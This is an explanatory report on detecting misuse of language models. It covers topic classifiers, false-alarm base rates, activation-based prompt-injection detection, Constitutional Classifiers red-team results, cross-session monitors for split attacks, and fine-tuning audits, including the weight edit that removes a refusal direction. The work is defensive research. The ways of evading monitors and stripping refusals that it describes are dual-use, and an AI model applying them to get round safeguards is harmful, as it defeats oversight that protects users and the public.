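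The test is fairly easy because GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. On messages written by Llama 3.1, the best classifier caught 94% of those it should have flagged, and 97% of its alarms were correct. Chua and colleagues warn that real customers may write differently, and their experiments cover mainly English and single messages. The method also needs an application with a clear purpose. The agency has used it internally since September 2024, and each check takes about 0.03 seconds on an older graphics processor.

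One version of the classifier also flagged 99% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The researchers had paired these prompts with random specialised applications, so nearly all of them were off-topic as well as harmful. The result therefore does not show that the classifier would flag a harmful but on-topic request, such as a customer asking a ticket assistant how to make an expired ticket look valid.

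A later system, *Fence* (2026), trains small language models to check both the message and the reply against a definition of the allowed topic. Checking the reply helps when a request only appears to be on topic. A domain certificate also examines the reply, but it provides a proven limit on the probability of each unwanted answer, while *Fence*'s classifiers have a measured error rate.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

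A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its detector catches 95% of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 950 abusive sessions and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the flags would be false alarms.

| | Abusive | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
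| Sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would punish more than ten innocent customers for each guilty one. If employees spent five minutes on each alarm, the review would take over 900 hours.

The same detector would be far more useful if freeloaders were more common. If 5% of sessions were requests for free coding help, about 83% of its alarms would be correct. Likewise, the agency's 99% figure holds only for a test in which half of the messages are off-topic.

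Requiring a second piece of evidence can greatly reduce false positives. In the example, an alarm is 95 times as likely in an abusive session as in a legitimate one, since $0.95/0.01 = 95$. One alarm therefore raises the odds of abuse from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999. A second, independent alarm would raise them to 9,025 to 999, a probability of about 90%. If the provider acted only after both alarms, it would catch about 902 of the abusive sessions and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate ones.

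Alarms in the same session are rarely independent. A chemistry teacher who triggers one alarm will probably trigger another with the next question. If half of the wrongly flagged sessions also triggered a second alarm, 4,995 sessions would be wrongly flagged twice, and only 15% of the double alarms would be correct. If the provider waits for more evidence, the model may already have answered the first harmful request. The provider also has to keep a record of the conversation to combine the evidence.

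### Activations before and after outside text

Planted instructions can be harmless in themselves. A request to translate a summary into French is a problem only if it comes from somebody else's web page and not from the user. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, therefore measured the effect of outside text on the model. Their tool, TaskTracker, records the activations for the last token after the model has processed the user's request, and again after it has also processed the outside text. The difference is

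$$\Delta = a(\text{request and outside text}) - a(\text{request})$$

A simple linear classifier uses $\Delta$ to estimate whether the outside text contained instructions. The researchers trained it on planted questions and ordinary tasks, then tested it on other kinds of instructions, including jailbreaks and malicious requests.

The table shows results for Phi-3, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, alongside two commercial developers' classifiers. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with planted instructions gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

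| Detector | Main test set | Harder private set, about 13,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar texts | not tested | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.974 | 0.728 |

The harder set included very long documents, several languages, program code and subtler instructions. The fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.934 could matter a great deal in use, because AUC summarises every possible alarm threshold, whereas a deployer has to choose one. If the scores of clean and planted texts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.996 would catch about 92% of planted instructions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUC of 0.934 would catch only about 42%.

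TaskTracker can distinguish instructions from similar wording that belongs to the text. In one test, the clean documents contained the same questions that were planted as instructions in the other documents, but as natural parts of a paragraph. On a smaller Phi-3 model, the AUC was 0.997 with activations from a late layer and 0.577 with those from an early one. The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model had carried out the instruction, so detection does not mean that an attack succeeded.

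The method treats the user's own request as legitimate, so it cannot detect a customer who asks the ticket assistant for Python code. It also requires access to activations, which a deployer who rents a model through an ordinary interface does not have.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built to catch jailbreaks on a few especially dangerous subjects. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry lessons but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples based on the list, and the developers train one classifier on prompts and another on replies. The reply classifier reassesses the reply after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

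In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so this is close to the false-alarm rate. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

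The researchers had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused many more legitimate requests than the later one, which is the system with the low false-alarm rate.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a cheaper successor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two separate filters with one that judges each reply together with its prompt. They then added a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses activations the protected model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

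$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

During training, the researchers combined evidence on a small scale by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not be enough to stop an answer.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, as in 2025 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
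| One filter for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The evidence for lower cost is strong, but the evidence for greater security is weaker because the final system's result is based on a single weakness. Even if the final system were only as secure as the 2025 design, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in 198,000 attempts.

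The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a false alarm rate of 0.05% instead of 1%, the detector in the earlier example would produce about 500 false alarms instead of 9,990. If it still caught 95% of abuse, 66% of its alarms would be correct, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure the share of abuse caught in real traffic. The classifiers also cover only weapons-related subjects, so they would not prevent most other forms of repurposing.

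### Evidence from several sessions

A task split into acceptable pieces may leave no single session worth flagging. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared a detector that judged each session separately with one that pooled all the sessions of a user. Their detector, Magnet, uses a list of components that experts consider necessary for particular attacks. For each session $j$, a language model records which components the assistant supplied, as a list of zeros and ones $v_j$. Magnet combines the lists into one record,

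$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a component stays on the record once any session has supplied it. Magnet flags the user when the record contains a large enough share of the components of one attack.

On 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. About 96% of the first detector's alarms and 95% of Magnet's were correct. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet falsely flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones, twice the first detector's rate. At that rate, if one in every 1,000 users were an attacker, only about 2% of Magnet's alarms would be correct.

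A record that only grows could also become less reliable over time. A web developer may ask for a login page in March and code for sending e-mail in June, and both could be parts of a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away their passwords. Isak and Dressman also assume that the attacker uses one account and does not adapt. Magnet's list is also a limitation, because *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) assumes that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. The benchmark notes, however, that an agent working through a split task often does something harmful, such as collecting passwords, well before the last step. A monitor may therefore be able to intervene without recognising the final aim.

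*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines evidence from different accounts. The system gives each request a suspicion score, then converts its text into a list of numbers and places the request in the group with the most similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines the most suspicious items together. Comparing a new request with the groups takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

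The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among ordinary conversations with AI agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Combined evidence | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
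| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Combined evidence | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Combining evidence helped at both ratios, but the false-alarm rates are high for a commercial service. At a rate of 1.47%, a service would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 ordinary conversations, more than the 272 harmful conversations mixed in with them. Abuse may also be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and Brown and colleagues found that combining evidence helps less as ordinary traffic grows.

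Only about 1% of requests take noticeably longer with this method, so most customers see little delay. Attackers can still make progress before the monitor detects them. At a setting that caught 85% of campaigns, slow detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor.

The loss of privacy is a larger drawback. Magnet can discard the conversations and keep only its list of components, but a model must first examine every session. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps suspicious excerpts and compares them with excerpts from other customers, who may be innocent. Deleting the records after a month would protect customers but also remove the evidence of slower campaigns.

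### Auditing fine-tuning

A provider that offers fine-tuning can examine the customer's training examples, but ten harmful ones were enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about ten in a harmless set of 1,000, so the provider could not tell that set from one with ten harmful examples by counting flags. The provider could remove every flagged example, but if the filter had a 95% chance of catching each harmful example independently, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of ten got through.

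The provider has to test the fine-tuned model even if its filter is perfect, because training on ordinary instructions also weakened refusals. A test with 20 forbidden requests would easily reveal a large change. After training on the ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo would typically give about 18 harmful replies, compared with none or one before. A model with a narrow change could pass such a test, because some fine-tuned models misbehave mainly on prompts that resemble their training data. An auditor who has that data can write test prompts in the same style.

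With an open-weight model, an auditor can compare the altered weights with the published ones. The edit that removes the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ changes a grid of weights $W$ to

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} W$$

The difference $W' - W$ between the altered and original weights is one column multiplied by one row, and the column is the same for every altered weight matrix. Ordinary training of all the weights is unlikely to leave this pattern. Low-rank adapters leave a similar but less specific trace, and people use them for many harmless purposes. Comparing weights shows that somebody changed the model and sometimes how, but the auditor usually has to test the model's answers to find out what it now does.

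### What a fair test requires

Published defences are often less effective against attackers who adapt to them. A fair test therefore has to let skilled people study the defence, see the results of their attempts and change their approach. Testing against a fixed collection of older attacks shows only whether the defence stops those attacks.

Brown and colleagues gave six testers two months and full access to the monitor's scores and groups. The testers made over 100,000 attacks, and the researchers improved the monitor in response. This makes the test more demanding than most, though the results cover successive versions of the monitor, not just the final one. The TaskTracker researchers wrote two kinds of instruction meant to hide a planted task, and neither worked. This is weaker evidence because they did not use a computer search to find more effective instructions.

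What testers find also depends on their skill. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter that preceded the final 2026 system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Testers should also attack the complete service. During the 2025 trial, a programming error outside the classifier let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Finally, researchers should measure false alarms on real traffic, using the same classifier version and threshold that the attackers faced. Otherwise, a developer could report security results from a strict filter alongside the lower false-alarm rate of a lenient one.

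### Who can detect what

| Party | What they can examine | What they usually cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Prompts, replies, activations, many customers' accounts, fine-tuning data | What customers later do with the outputs |
| Deployer | The application's purpose, its users' sessions, documents and tool use | Activations of a rented model, the same person's use of other services |
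| Cloud host | Accounts, payments, computing use, network traffic | The purpose of a customer's private model |
| Affected person | Notices, decisions and other consequences | Which model or hidden comparison caused them |

Deployers are in the best position to notice off-topic use, because they know what the application is for. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that deployers log every stage of a request, including where retrieved documents came from and whether a tool's reply has the expected format. For example, a field that should contain only "yes" or "no" is suspicious if it contains a sentence of instructions. The paper does not measure how many attacks such logs would reveal.

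None of this helps when the operator is repurposing the model, since the operator controls the logs. An inspector would learn more from the operator's stored data. A shop that counts smiling customers needs only the labels, so it would have trouble explaining stored feature vectors, particularly next to a list of names. Vendors could make the misuse harder by selling a sealed device that returns only labels. But an operator with full access to the model can copy the vectors to another computer, and an employee who reports the practice may then be the only source of evidence.

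Someone who downloads a model's public weights can remove its refusals and run it on their own computer without involving a developer or deployer, so nobody else sees the prompts. If they rent hardware, the cloud host might notice heavy computing, but it looks much like legitimate research. A website that distributes models can test altered versions that people upload, but not those they keep private. If the local model sends some questions to a commercial one, the commercial provider can look for patterns across them. Otherwise, the first person able to notice may be someone who receives a fraudulent e-mail or investigates a break-in, and they may be unable to tell that a model was involved.
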